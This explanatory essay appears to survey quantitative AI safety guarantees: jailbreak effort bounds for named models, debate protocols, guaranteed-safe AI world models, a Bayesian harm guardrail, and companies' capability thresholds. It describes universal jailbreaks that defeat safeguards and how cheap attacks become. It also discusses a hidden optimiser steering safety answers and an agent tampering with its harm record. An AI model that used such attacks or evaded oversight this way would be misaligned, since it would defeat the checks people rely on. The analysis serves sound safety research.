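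The attacker's skill also matters. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. Davies describes a similar improvement, from ten minutes to seven hours, which is still only one working day for an expert. The effort also depends on the topic. Davies contrasts five hours of work for biological misuse with ten minutes for other harmful content.

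Two tests of the same model can give very different results, as they did for GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for less than about $14,000. But according to a summary of OpenAI's system card by Penligent, a security vendor, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing up to launch, including some that took only hours to develop.

Both results can be correct. AISI's testers had extensive "grey-box" access, meaning more information about the system or more access to it than an ordinary user has. FAR.AI's price is for a low-effort attacker. FAR.AI also counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, while Anthropic's contests required detailed answers to every question on a list. FAR.AI calls its result "not a certificate of safety", and for some models expert attackers found about ten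 times as many universal jailbreaks. A buyer who saw only the $14,000 figure could badly overestimate the protection against experts.

People can also disagree about whether an attack succeeded. Value The Markets' *Anthropic Addresses Jailbreak Claims Against Claude Fable 5 AI Model* reports that external testers spent over 1,000 hours on Claude Fable 5 before its launch without finding a universal bypass. Soon after the June 2026 launch, a researcher claimed to have bypassed the model's safeguards. Anthropic replied that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs and that the others contained only general, publicly available information, according to Kovacs, a journalist at SecurityWeek. A list of questions and a grading rule fixed in advance would have made the dispute much easier to settle.

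Some announcements contain no effort figure. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than GPT-5.6 Sol, but gives no hours or costs. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives a refusal rate of 91.5% on a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59%. That rate measures how often the chosen attacks fail, but not how long an attacker who learns from each refusal would need to succeed.

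### Why effort bounds age

The effort needed to defeat a safeguard falls as attackers' tools improve. The hash function SHA-1 produces a 160-bit fingerprint, so finding a collision should have taken about 2^80 computations. In 2005 Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues described an attack that needed about 2^69, and in 2017 another team published a collision after about 2^63. The work required had fallen by a factor of about 130,000 without any change to the function.

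Cryptographers prepare for this by leaving a wide margin. Each extra bit in a key doubles the work of trying every key and adds almost none for the user. AI developers have no comparable setting that doubles the effort a jailbreak takes, and published margins are sometimes only hours of work.

Better models can do more of the attacker's work. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best defended systems. A result such as "3,000 hours by volunteers" is then a poorer measure of what an attacker needs, which may be computing power more than time. If the price of an attack halved every six months, a bound of $14,000 would fall to $875 in two years. Also, once somebody publishes a jailbreak, other attackers can use it for almost nothing until the developer blocks it.

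Developers can strengthen their safeguards too, and OpenAI tests new models against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds. But each repaired version needs its own test. After AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours, OpenAI updated them several times, and AISI could not verify the final version. The six-hour figure therefore applies to the safeguards before those updates. Developers of open-weight models can't update copies that people have already downloaded.

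An effort bound should therefore name the tools the testers used and give a date after which the developer must repeat the test. It should also lapse early if a much stronger attack tool appears.

### Limits on the overseer's effort

A proof can sometimes give a bound that doesn't weaken as the adversary gains computing power. Debate protocols are designed to give such a bound while limiting the overseer's effort. In a debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a human judge decides between them. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018 for tasks too long for a person to check in full.

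*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) considers a task of T small steps, some of which need human judgement, such as deciding whether a medical study has a clear flaw. One debater writes out every step. The other points to a step it disputes, and the judge checks only that step. If people always give the same answer to the same question, the honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The honest debater's work grows only slightly faster than T.

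The theorem says that the judge needs O(1) human judgements. This notation means that some fixed number is enough however long the task is, but it doesn't give the number. For the more realistic case in which people's answers vary, the paper states a protocol with explicit constants, so we can calculate one. It depends on K, which measures how sensitive the outcome is to human opinion. If the chance of a "yes" to each question changes by at most one percentage point, the chance of a final "yes" may change by at most K points. To settle a disputed step, the judge collects

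192 × d² × ln 100 judgements, where d is 150K rounded up.

A constant number of human judgements can still be very large. For K = 1, d is 150 and the judge needs about 20 million human judgements, each of a single step. The right side is then guaranteed to win only 60% of the time. Raising this to 99% by majority vote takes about 130 debates, or up to 2.6 billion judgements. The constants make the proof work and are probably far from the smallest possible. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked the theorem in Lean with different constants, and they recommend trusting those over the ones in the paper.

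*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound with no hidden constant. It describes the task as a circuit of s logic gates, each of which computes one bit from two others. One debater writes down the output of every gate, and the other names a gate whose output is wrong. The judge reads the gate's number, which takes log₂ s bits, then its claimed output and two inputs. The total is log₂ s + 3 bits, or 23 bits for about a million gates. Any function that depends on all of a million input bits needs at least 20, so the bound can't be improved much. However, the result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a task already written as an exact circuit. A judge would also find it far harder to assess a medical study than to read one bit.

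Real debaters have limited computing power, which creates the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a huge number is prime, although it is the product of two large primes. The debater divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that each range contains none. A quick test shows the opponent that the number isn't prime, but finding a range that contains a factor could take too long on any computer, so the opponent can't identify which claim is false.

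*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate. The prover splits its claim into q subclaims, and the estimator estimates the probability that each is true. The prover must then pick a subclaim whose probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this for d levels, and a human judges the last claim. If neither model can find the false subclaim, the estimator can spread its doubt over all of them, and the prover gains almost nothing.

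The theorem guarantees an honest prover a small average reward if the prover knows the answer to every subclaim and its argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. An argument that a majority of studies support a drug because two-thirds of them do has ρ = 4, regardless of the number of studies. An argument that needs all q subclaims to be true has ρ = q, by the union bound. The protocol may reject a correct argument if it is unstable, which is safer than accepting an incorrect one.

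A single debate needs little human effort, but the estimator may need a great deal of computing. Its bound is proportional to

q × 2^(3q) × n × d² / η²

where n is the length of the question and η is the extra reward that a dishonest prover might still get. For q = 2, the part that depends on q is 128, and for q = 10 it is about 11 billion. The honest prover's guaranteed reward is only 1/ρ^(d+1), so η has to be smaller than that. With ρ = 4 and d = 10, 1/η² is then more than 17 trillion. The protocol saves work over writing out the full argument only when ρ is much smaller than q, but a large q makes the bound enormous. The advantage is therefore asymptotic, and the theorem doesn't show that it appears for problems of a practical size.

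Proofs can also contain mistakes. An earlier version of this paper had an error in its main theorem because of how it defined stability. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and corrected the error.

All these protocols depend on the judge's answers. The 2023 paper allows answers to vary at random, but leaves open what happens when people are consistently wrong about some questions. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) also object in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate assumes that the two models are equally able and that one of them is truthful, which may not be realistic.

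Some proposed protocols use one untrusted model and no opponent. In one setting, the result must stay the same even if a small share of the human answers is wrong, so the judge can check a random sample of them. If more than 1% of the answers are wrong, a sample of 299 has at least a 95% chance of including a wrong one. The model must also prove that it used the answers correctly. The version with the fewest rounds is secure only against models with limited computing power.

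No such protocol can work for every task, because if the result depends on every answer, the judge has to check them all. Chen and colleagues use a long legal contract as an example of a document that is impractical for people to read in full, but even one error in a contract may be unacceptable. The 2023 debate paper, which uses the same example, mentions misplaced commas that cost companies and governments millions of dollars.

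## Bounding the probability of harm with a model of the world

The bounds described so far limit things that a developer can count or measure, such as steps, misses, changed pixels and hours of attack. They do not limit harm, which happens outside the system and depends on how the system's outputs affect people and things. To bound the probability of harm, the developer also needs a description of the world outside the system.

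Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to build AI systems around such a description. They call a system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee that rests on three parts:

- The world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof or a bound showing that the system meets the specification in the world model.

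One of their examples is a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. Its world model relates molecular structures to disease, its specification requires the system to reject sequences that could help make a pathogen, and the verifier checks that the risk from each accepted sequence stays below a set limit. The guarantee comes from checking the AI system's output, so nobody has to understand how the system works inside.

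Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would give if it worked.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Judges' intuitions | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, tested against human-made ones | Plain language that a black-box AI interprets | Standard tests |
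| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Tests with randomised details |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physics | Formal logic in which neural networks supply some concepts | Automated attacks using inputs and outputs |
| 5 | None needed, because the specification covers all possible worlds | Parts that AI wrote and people audited | Automated attacks that also use internal states |
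| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | A search that would cover every input in unlimited time |
| 7 | | Everything people might want | The same, combined with attacks that use internal states |
| 8 | | | The same, with a formula for how much is still uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | | | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

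Verifiers at levels 6 and 7 give asymptotic guarantees, meaning they would eventually find every failure. An operator who stops the search after a week, however, learns nothing definite about any remaining failures. The definition of guaranteed safe AI allows asymptotic guarantees, although Dalrymple and colleagues want level 8 or above for strong guarantees. A high grade for the verifier also doesn't make up for a low grade for the world model, so a level 9 bound calculated in a level 1 simulator is only as reliable as the simulator.

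### What ARIA set out to show

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, put £59 million behind the idea. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's original thesis, planned a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would let an autonomous agent act only within agreed specifications. Each of the three technical areas was to answer one doubt:

- Tools for writing models and checking proofs would answer the claim that nobody can formally specify real-world safety.
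- Machine-learning research would answer the claim that provably safe systems can't compete economically.
- Applications would answer the claim that nobody would use them.

The programme was to end by demonstrating a guaranteed system that outperformed existing operations in at least one narrow domain, such as balancing an electricity grid. In April 2025 the University of Oxford announced that nine teams across the UK would work on the applications (*Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025).

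ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part later that year and moved the £18 million set aside for it to the tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the programme would more likely than not have selected no team, because ordinary frontier models would soon have many of the required abilities anyway. In May 2026 the programme's new director, Ammann, added in *Safeguarded AI*, a new version of the thesis, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to build an open-source toolkit with which large numbers of AI agents can produce formally verified software, hardware designs and models.

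ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's current web page, lists eight cybersecurity projects that share £22 million. ARIA has dropped the second round of funding for physical applications, though the existing projects will finish. One of these projects has built mathematical models of pharmaceutical supply chains after interviewing more than 80 people who work in the field. The programme ends in late 2027.

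ARIA says it made the change because of the pace of AI progress and the politics around it, so this is not evidence that the method fails. But it does make the programme less likely to answer its original question of whether an AI system can run something like a power grid better than people do while staying within a proven limit on harm.

### Bounding harm by the most cautious plausible theory

We can never be certain that a world model is correct, so a guarantee has to allow for several. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, derive a bound that does this. They assume that one of a set of theories about the world is correct, but that nobody knows which. Each theory gives a probability that an action will cause harm, and the highest of these can't be lower than the correct theory's. This bound is usually far too strict, so they leave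 out theories that fit the data badly.

The calculation starts with a prior, the probability that each theory has before any data arrive. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by how well the theory predicted the observations and rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives the posterior. The guardrail then works as follows:

1. Rank the theories from the highest posterior to the lowest.
2. Keep a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and every theory above it.
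3. Take the highest probability of harm that any remaining theory gives to the proposed action.
4. Reject the action if this probability is above the permitted limit.

The theorem requires α to be smaller than δ times the prior of the true theory. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the bound is at least as high as the true probability of harm for every action, at all times simultaneously. The data needn't be independent.

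The proof depends on how low the true theory's posterior can fall. Suppose the theory's prior is 10%, so one divided by its posterior starts at 10. Bengio and colleagues show that, when the true theory generates the data, this quantity never rises on average. Because it is also never negative, it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value, which is 200 and corresponds to a posterior of 0.5%. If α is below 0.5%, the guardrail therefore keeps the true theory with at least 95% probability, and the maximum in the third step then includes the true probability of harm.

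### An example with three theories

Suppose an agent at a waterworks proposes to open a valve fully, and the operator permits at most a 1% chance of a burst pipe. The three theories are that the valve is sound, worn or cracked, and each predicts how often a pressure gauge reads high.

| Theory | Prior | Chance of a high reading | Chance of a burst | Posterior after 10 readings, 1 high | Posterior after 140 readings, 14 high |
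|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 60% | 10% | 0.1% | 74.0% | 99.7% |
| Worn | 30% | 20% | 2% | 25.7% | 0.29% |
| Cracked | 10% | 50% | 40% | 0.31% | Almost 0 |

After ten readings, the average chance of a burst, weighted by the posteriors, is 0.7%. A guardrail that used this average would let the agent open the valve.

For 95% confidence whichever theory is true, α must be below 0.5%, which is 5% of the smallest prior. With α = 0.4%, the guardrail drops the cracked theory and keeps the other two. The bound is then 2%, so the guardrail rejects the action. For 99% confidence, α must be below 0.1%, which keeps the cracked theory in and raises the bound to 40%.

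After 140 readings in the same proportion, the worn theory also drops out at 95% confidence. The bound falls to 0.1%, so the agent may open the valve. At 99% confidence, with α = 0.09%, the agent would have to wait for about 180 readings.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler result for independent data. The guardrail picks the theory with the highest product of posterior and probability of harm, and uses that theory's probability of harm as the bound. After ten readings this is the worn theory, which again gives 2%. But the theorem guarantees only that the bound holds after some number of observations N. It doesn't give N, so an operator can't tell whether ten readings are enough. If the valve is cracked, the true chance of a burst is 20 times the bound.

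A third result has no such gap, but its bound can exceed 100%, which makes it vacuous. The bound is that highest product divided by δ times the prior of the true theory. For the cracked theory at 95% confidence, this is 0.00513 divided by 0.005, or about 103%.

### What the theorem assumes

The true theory must be in the collection and have a prior above zero. In the example, the guarantee fails if the valve is sound but connected to the wrong pipe, because none of the three theories allows for that. The collection must also be countable, meaning that its theories can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The guardrail needs exact posteriors. Each theory must also give a probability of harm, so somebody must have defined what counts as harm.

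Choosing α is also difficult in practice, because nobody knows the prior of the true theory. In the example we could use the smallest of the three priors. An infinite collection has no smallest prior, so the developer has to assume that the true theory's prior is above some number, and the stated confidence depends on that number.

More data can't always fix overcaution. Suppose we add a theory in which the valve has a hidden flaw that doesn't affect the gauge. It predicts the same readings as the sound theory but gives a 40% chance of a burst. If its prior is one-sixtieth of the sound theory's, its posterior stays at that ratio forever, or about 1.6% once the other theories have negligible posteriors. The guardrail keeps the theory and never lets the agent open the valve. Someone would have to inspect the valve itself to get evidence against the flaw. Bengio and colleagues list this kind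 of overcaution as the first of six open problems.

In the paper's experiment, an agent had up to 25 turns to choose among ten options, whose rewards depended on a hidden string of ten bits. The game ended in an explosion if a reward was too high. There were 1,024 possible strings with equal priors, so 95% confidence requires α below about 0.005%, and the theorem gives no guarantee above about 0.1%. With α close to zero, the guardrail prevented most explosions by rejecting almost every action. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average over theories.

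Even a guardrail given the true theory allowed many explosions when the limit was 10% per action, because the risk accumulated over 25 turns.

### Guarantees in the limit and at every training step

Nobody can calculate exact posteriors over a realistic collection of theories, so a real guardrail would use a neural network to approximate them. Bengio points out in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that such networks can approach the exact posterior as computing power grows, even with fixed data. More computing power could therefore tighten the bound, although in most accounts of catastrophe it makes AI more dangerous.

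Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, analyse a network of this kind, called the Predictor. Its training data separate facts from claims, so a newspaper's statement that a drug works becomes "the newspaper stated that the drug works". Training rewards the Predictor only for matching the posterior, not for what happens after someone uses its answers. A guardrail withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that giving it would raise the odds of harm too far above the odds if no answer were given.

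At the lowest possible training loss, the Predictor equals the exact posterior, and its guarded answers are safe if the exact posterior is good enough to run the guardrail. But real training stops earlier. If the Predictor's errors shrink towards zero, the accuracy results show that for any tolerance there is a training time at which seriously overconfident answers are rare, but they include no formula for that time. A developer with a partly trained Predictor therefore can't use these results to rule out that its guarded answers would raise the odds of harm above a set threshold.

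The paper's main theorem covers every training step t:

probability that the Predictor at step t is dangerous ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Bengio and colleagues define the two factors by sorting all possible Predictors into bands by training loss. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band under random initialization. C_bad limits how much training can multiply the share of dangerous Predictors within a band. The "no large enrichment" assumption is that C_bad is not large.

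For example, suppose that in every band at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous, and that training makes dangerous ones at most 1,000 times more common within a band. Then at most one in a million is dangerous in each band after training, so the overall probability of a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million, however training moves between bands. The extra assumption gives the same bound at every training step instead of only guaranteeing eventual safety, so the developer doesn't need to know how fast training converges.

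### Putting numbers on the assumption

The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm needs many coordinated errors. If a harmful plan needs the guardrail to give 50 wrong "safe" verdicts, and a random Predictor gives each one independently with probability 10%, the chance of all 50 is 10^−50. But one shared flaw, such as a blind spot for a certain poison, could make the errors occur together and raise that chance to as much as 10%. Bengio and colleagues limit the theorem to harms that need many deviations or very large ones, which excludes some simple blind spots but does not establish how rare the others are.

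They argue that C_bad is small because training contains no signal that favours harm. They forbid developers to reward a Predictor, or even to choose between saved versions of it, based on what happened after deployment. Any enrichment of dangerous Predictors would then have to come from an accidental link between them and features that training does favour.

The assumption excludes nothing unless it specifies a number for C_bad. Some value of C_bad always exists, because training can increase a share of one in a billion by a factor of at most a billion, but that value gives a vacuous bound of 100%.

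Measuring the factors looks impractical. To estimate R_shell at low loss, a developer would have to draw randomly initialised networks that already predict well, which almost never occur. The developer could instead train many Predictors and count the dangerous ones, which tests the product of the two factors directly. By the arithmetic for failure rates, supporting a limit of one in a million at 95% confidence would require training about three million Predictors independently and finding none dangerous. The developer would also need a reliable way to recognise a dangerous Predictor.

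Small experiments could still refute an optimistic limit. If three of 100 small Predictors turned out to be dangerous, nobody could defend a limit of one in a million for that training method. A reviewer can also read the training code to check that no results from deployment feed back into training. That check covers only part of what the argument needs, and Bengio and colleagues concede that their formal version of the requirement is "difficult to test or certify from black-box behavior".

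The theorem measures harm against the exact posterior, not against the real world. If the data contain no sign that a chemical is toxic, the Predictor can match the posterior perfectly and still approve the chemical. The theorem also leaves out misuse, honest mistakes, attacks through crafted prompts, and agents built on top of the Predictor.

### Whether a model of the physical world can be verified

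A proof about a world model applies to the real world only as far as the model is accurate, and critics doubt that anyone can establish the accuracy of a model of a world that contains people, weather and markets. Even verified computer systems lend this doubt some support. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into some of them by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs didn't cover. They also note that a perfect model of physics wouldn't by itself show whether a molecule is toxic, since that depends on facts about human cells.

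Their main reply is that the guarantee can include the model's uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the system provably meets its specification in the model for n steps, it meets the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in 10,000, this lower bound is 99.0% for 100 steps and 90.5% for 1,000.

This makes the doubt precise, but someone has to supply a value for ε. To guarantee 99% over 1,000 steps, ε can be at most about one in 100,000. Supporting that bound by testing takes about 300,000 error-free steps, and the result covers only conditions like those in the test. An agent that searches hard for good plans may also find rare situations where the model is wrong. The proof therefore moves much of the testing from the AI system to the world model. This is still useful, because a developer can check many AI systems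 against one well-tested model.

People's behaviour is hard to predict, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a model that specifies only the set of actions people might take, and a proof that covers all of them. The check of the stop controller used the same method when it allowed the language model to make any choice. But a wide enough set will include behaviour that makes almost any system unsafe. For example, a car can't avoid every collision if the model allows other drivers to do anything.

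They also argue that an AI system that can carry out a complicated takeover must be able to predict the world reliably, so accurate enough models must be possible. This doesn't show that a model accurate enough for verification is possible, because an attacker has to predict the course of only one plan that works, while a verifier has to cover every harmful plan. The attacker's knowledge may also be stored in a neural network that nobody can audit.

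Their most general reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Regulators can then challenge specific assumptions, and a monitor can switch control to a simpler backup system when observations contradict the model. These are good reasons to write the model down, but they don't show that the resulting bound will be low enough to use.

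The evidence is strongest for narrower claims. Ammann cites a US military research programme whose verified software components, including an operating system core called seL4, withstood sustained attacks by red teams on real systems such as a crewed helicopter. The proofs covered the software and didn't show that the helicopter would fly safely.

### Whether anyone can specify harm

Suppose a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice to stop a medicine is harmful depends on the patient, the dose and what the patient does next, and people disagree about some cases even when they know all the facts. A developer can use a measurable substitute, such as hospital admissions. However, a system that optimises hard for a substitute tends to find cases where the substitute no longer tracks the real aim, such as patients too ill to reach a hospital.

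Dalrymple and colleagues accept that this is difficult but offer several replies. Safety can be easier to define for a whole system than for its parts. For example, "the car doesn't hit anyone" is fairly clear, while nobody can write a formula for "recognises pedestrians correctly". Some useful specifications are narrow, such as requiring that a DNA synthesiser can't make any of certain listed pathogens, or that a chip stops working outside a permitted area. AI systems could help by finding cases where two draft specifications give different results. Most other approaches also need someone to formalise what an AI system should aim for.

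The narrow examples are convincing because they replace "harm" with a list or a location. But they leave out harm that isn't on the list, such as a new pathogen, which is the kind of harm the objection is about.

Bengio and colleagues' 2024 bound also treats the meaning of harm as uncertain. Theories can differ in how they interpret a rule written in plain language, and the guardrail uses the strictest plausible interpretation. The developer doesn't have to define harm formally but does need data that carry information about it, and the paper leaves collecting such data to future work. The method can also block useful actions. For example, the guardrail may reject every investment if one plausible reading of "harm" includes any financial loss.

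### Whether the assumptions contain the conclusion

The theorem about training steps follows almost immediately from its premises. If dangerous Predictors are rare in every band and training doesn't make them much more common, training will rarely produce one. A sceptic can object that the second premise restates the alignment problem, since the worry has always been that training might favour dangerous systems.

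Bengio and colleagues answer that the premise has independent support, because the training process has no signal about consequences. This is a good argument against a Predictor that learns to steer events because steering was rewarded, but a weaker one against goals that arise by accident. They concede that a hidden optimiser in the network's weights could give coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. They reply that this would need a coordinated pattern of errors, and that such patterns are rare and get no help from training, which is the claim the sceptic doubts.

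Dalrymple and colleagues would trust a world model based on physics only under conditions where the theories behind it are known to be accurate, so the specification must require the system to stay within those conditions. This also looks circular, because the proof that the system stays within them uses the same model.

This is sound if the limits are stated independently of the model's accuracy, for example as a range of temperatures and pressures. Suppose tests show that the model predicts the next step correctly from every state in the range, and the proof shows that every permitted step from such a state ends in the range. By induction, a system that starts in the range never leaves it. But if the range is defined only as "wherever the model is accurate", nobody can check whether the system started there.

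The 2024 paper uses a similar argument for an agent that might tamper with the record of harm. One theory predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when the record shows harm. The two agree as long as the record is correct, so the data can't distinguish between them. If α is small enough, the guardrail very probably keeps both, and if the first theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can reject the first attempt to tamper. If an attempt gets through, the false record becomes evidence against the true theory, and the guardrail may eventually drop that theory.

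## Writing capability thresholds that outsiders can measure

Developers who can't bound the probability of harm usually set limits on what their models can do. A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer or law requires a set response, such as stronger safeguards or a pause in development. In the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, companies agreed to define thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless the companies reduced those risks. Outsiders can hold a company to such a threshold only if they can tell when a model has crossed it.

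### The wording of three companies

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3.2, April 2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (version 2, April 2025) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (version 3.0, September 2025). The table shortens the wording and separates what an outsider could measure from what the company has left undefined.

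| Threshold | Condition | Measurable part | Undefined part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cyber | None | | |
| OpenAI High, cyber | The model automates whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or finds and exploits useful vulnerabilities | Whether it completes an attack on a test network | Which targets count, and how often it must succeed |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | The model helps with major attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | None directly | How much harm is severe |
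| Anthropic, known weapons | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons | How well such people do in a trial with and without the model | How much help is significant |
| OpenAI High, biology | The model gives novices "meaningful" help, compared with the tools of 2021 | The difference from a group that has only those tools | How much help is meaningful |
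| Google DeepMind, biology | The model helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | None directly | How much harm is severe |
| Anthropic, AI research | Progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | The rate of progress, once someone picks an index | The index, and what counts as plausible |
| OpenAI, AI research | A "generational" improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | The time between two models | What a generation is, and how many months |
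| Google DeepMind, AI research | Use of the model makes progress accelerate "substantially" | The historical rate, once someone picks an index | How much is substantial |

Only the thresholds for AI research include a number for how large the change must be. Checking OpenAI's "fifth of the time" requires a definition of a generation, and checking Anthropic's factor of two, which the next section examines, requires an agreed measure of progress. OpenAI's biology threshold is more precise than most in that it names the baseline for the comparison.

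Google DeepMind's cyber threshold is based on an outcome, while OpenAI's is based on an ability. A model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's, for instance if few attackers can get access to the model.

Anthropic has found its own wording hard to apply. In its April 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.7, the company conceded that it was hard to be confident whether a model passes the threshold for known weapons. It added that many models already cross the higher threshold, for novel weapons, if the words are taken "at face value". Anthropic still concluded that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the higher threshold, because a literal reading doesn't match the risk the policy is about, and signalled that it would probably revise the text. That may be sensible, but an outsider who applies the published words to the model will reach a different answer from the company.

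### An assessment of twelve frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the published safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored every company on every criterion and published the quotations and reasoning behind each score.

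Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could raise their scores substantially without new research.

Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, which is the largest risk it will accept, expressed as a probability and a severity. For example, a company could accept "at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that our models contribute to an incident that kills more than 50 people". The frameworks tend to use words like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Stelling and colleagues want companies to derive pairs of conditions from the tolerance. In each pair, if a model reaches a stated level on a test of dangerous ability, its safeguards must reach a stated level on a test of their strength. An explicit tolerance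 also lets people see when a company later weakens its standards.

These scores cover written commitments, so a company may behave better or worse than its score suggests. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and that scoring involves judgement. The assessment dates from December 2025, before Anthropic's 2026 revisions.

California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues point out that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. A company that promises to act when risk becomes "severe" is harder to fine than one that promises to act when a model completes an attack on a named test network, so the law gives companies a reason to keep their thresholds vague.

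### Turning cyber risk into an amount of harm

Anterola and colleagues try to put the different thresholds into one unit, expected harm per year. For each kind of attack, they calculate

expected harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds and h is the harm per success. The harm due to AI is the total with AI minus the total without it.

They assume 80 million attempts a year to steal passwords and take over accounts, a 10% chance of success, and $10,000 of harm per success. That makes $80 billion of harm a year without AI. If a model raised the number of attempts by 5% and the chance of success to 11% (both figures are invented), the harm would be 84 million × 0.11 × $10,000, or $92.4 billion. The model would then account for $12.4 billion a year.

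Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion of harm a year across ten kinds of attack. They call their inputs illustrative priors, starting guesses that better data should replace. They also chose the figures for each kind of attack to make the baseline add up to an outside estimate of $500 billion a year for all cybercrime, so the 80 million attempts are not independent evidence for the total.

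They compare the result with $1 billion, the damage at which a risk counts as catastrophic under SB 53. The outside estimate has a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and even at the bottom of this range the added harm is $13.6 billion. They conclude that the added harm from public access exceeds the limit across the whole range.

This check varies only the size of cybercrime and keeps AI's effect fixed at about 14% of the baseline, which is another guess. If AI added less than 1%, the harm at the bottom of the range would be below $1 billion. An effect that small seems unlikely for such a model, but the calculation only assumes a larger one. It also compares a yearly total, mostly from small crimes, with a legal limit for a single incident, as Anterola and colleagues acknowledge. Finally, it leaves out defenders' use of AI, which would reduce the total to $30.7 billion if it prevented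 three-quarters of the added harm from the simpler kinds of attack.

The calculation is more useful for deciding what to measure. Anterola and colleagues find that a developer that restricts access can keep the added harm below $1 billion only by cutting attackers' effective use to about 1.5% of what public access allows. An auditor could test whether a developer meets that limit by measuring how often identity checks fail, jailbreaks succeed and criminals take over approved accounts. No public body can yet compel companies to provide those figures for a shared threshold.

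### A cyber threshold that others can test

Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum threshold that doesn't depend on the dollar figures. It uses TLO, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. A developer must strengthen its safeguards once a model can complete the whole attack within 100 million tokens. The limit matters because success keeps rising with the number of tokens, so a model that always fails at 100 million might succeed with more.

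No model had completed the attack before April 2026, when GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six of ten. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High and introduced the safeguards its framework requires. Anthropic's policy contained no cyber threshold, so it did not require a specific response to Mythos Preview's stronger result, whereas the shared threshold would have applied to both models.

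Anterola and colleagues count the threshold as crossed if the lower confidence limit on the success rate is above zero. They intend this to prevent one lucky attempt from deciding the outcome, but one still can, because the exact binomial limit is above zero whenever there is at least one success. For one success in ten attempts, it is about 0.5%. The rule is therefore the same as requiring at least one success, and a model that succeeds 5% of the time would cross the threshold in 40% of ten-attempt tests.

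A stricter rule could require the lower limit to exceed 5%, which takes three successes in ten. Mythos Preview would cross that threshold and GPT-5.5 would not. Anterola and colleagues prefer zero because any other number needs justification, and reacting to a single success is reasonable for a rule that triggers safeguards.

The larger risk is reading too much into a test with no successes. The paper lists a success rate below 5% for three models that failed all of their ten or fifteen attempts. At 95% confidence, ten failures out of ten support only an upper limit of 26% on the success rate, and fifteen out of fifteen support 18%. Supporting a limit of 5% would take 59 attempts without a success.

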